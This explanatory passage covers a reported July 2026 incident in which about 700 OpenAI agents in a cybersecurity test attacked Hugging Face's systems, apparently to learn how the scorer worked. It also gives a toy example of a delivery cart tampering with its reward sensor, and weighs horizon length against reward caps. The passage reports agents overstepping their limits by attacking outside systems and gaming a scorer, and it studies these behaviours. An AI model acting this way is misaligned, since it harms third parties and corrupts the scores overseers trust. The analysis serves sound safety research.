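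In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake.

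Some protections that work on ordinary tasks are weaker on impossible ones. Suppose someone locks the delivery cart's door, so that no route can lead to a real delivery. The detour now scores −0.5, idling scores 0, and blocking the sensor still scores 0.3 with the delivery reward capped at 1. The cap was enough when the detour scored 0.5, but now the cart tampers at H = 7. At H = 6 it stays idle, so in this example a short horizon prevents tampering that the cap does not. Designers could also give the cart a small reward for correctly reporting that the door is locked, and any reward above 0.3 would make reporting the better choice.

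The investigation into the July attack does not show that a shorter horizon would have prevented it. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and the causes of its behavior in training were outside their remit. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and they warn that these agents made errors. Neither METR nor AISI ran a matched agent with a short horizon, so readers of their reports cannot separate the effect of the horizon from that of the model, its training, the prompts or the broken tasks. Researchers could isolate the horizon's effect by training copies of one model on the same tasks and scorers, varying only how many later steps count toward the reward for each action, and including some tasks with no honest solution.
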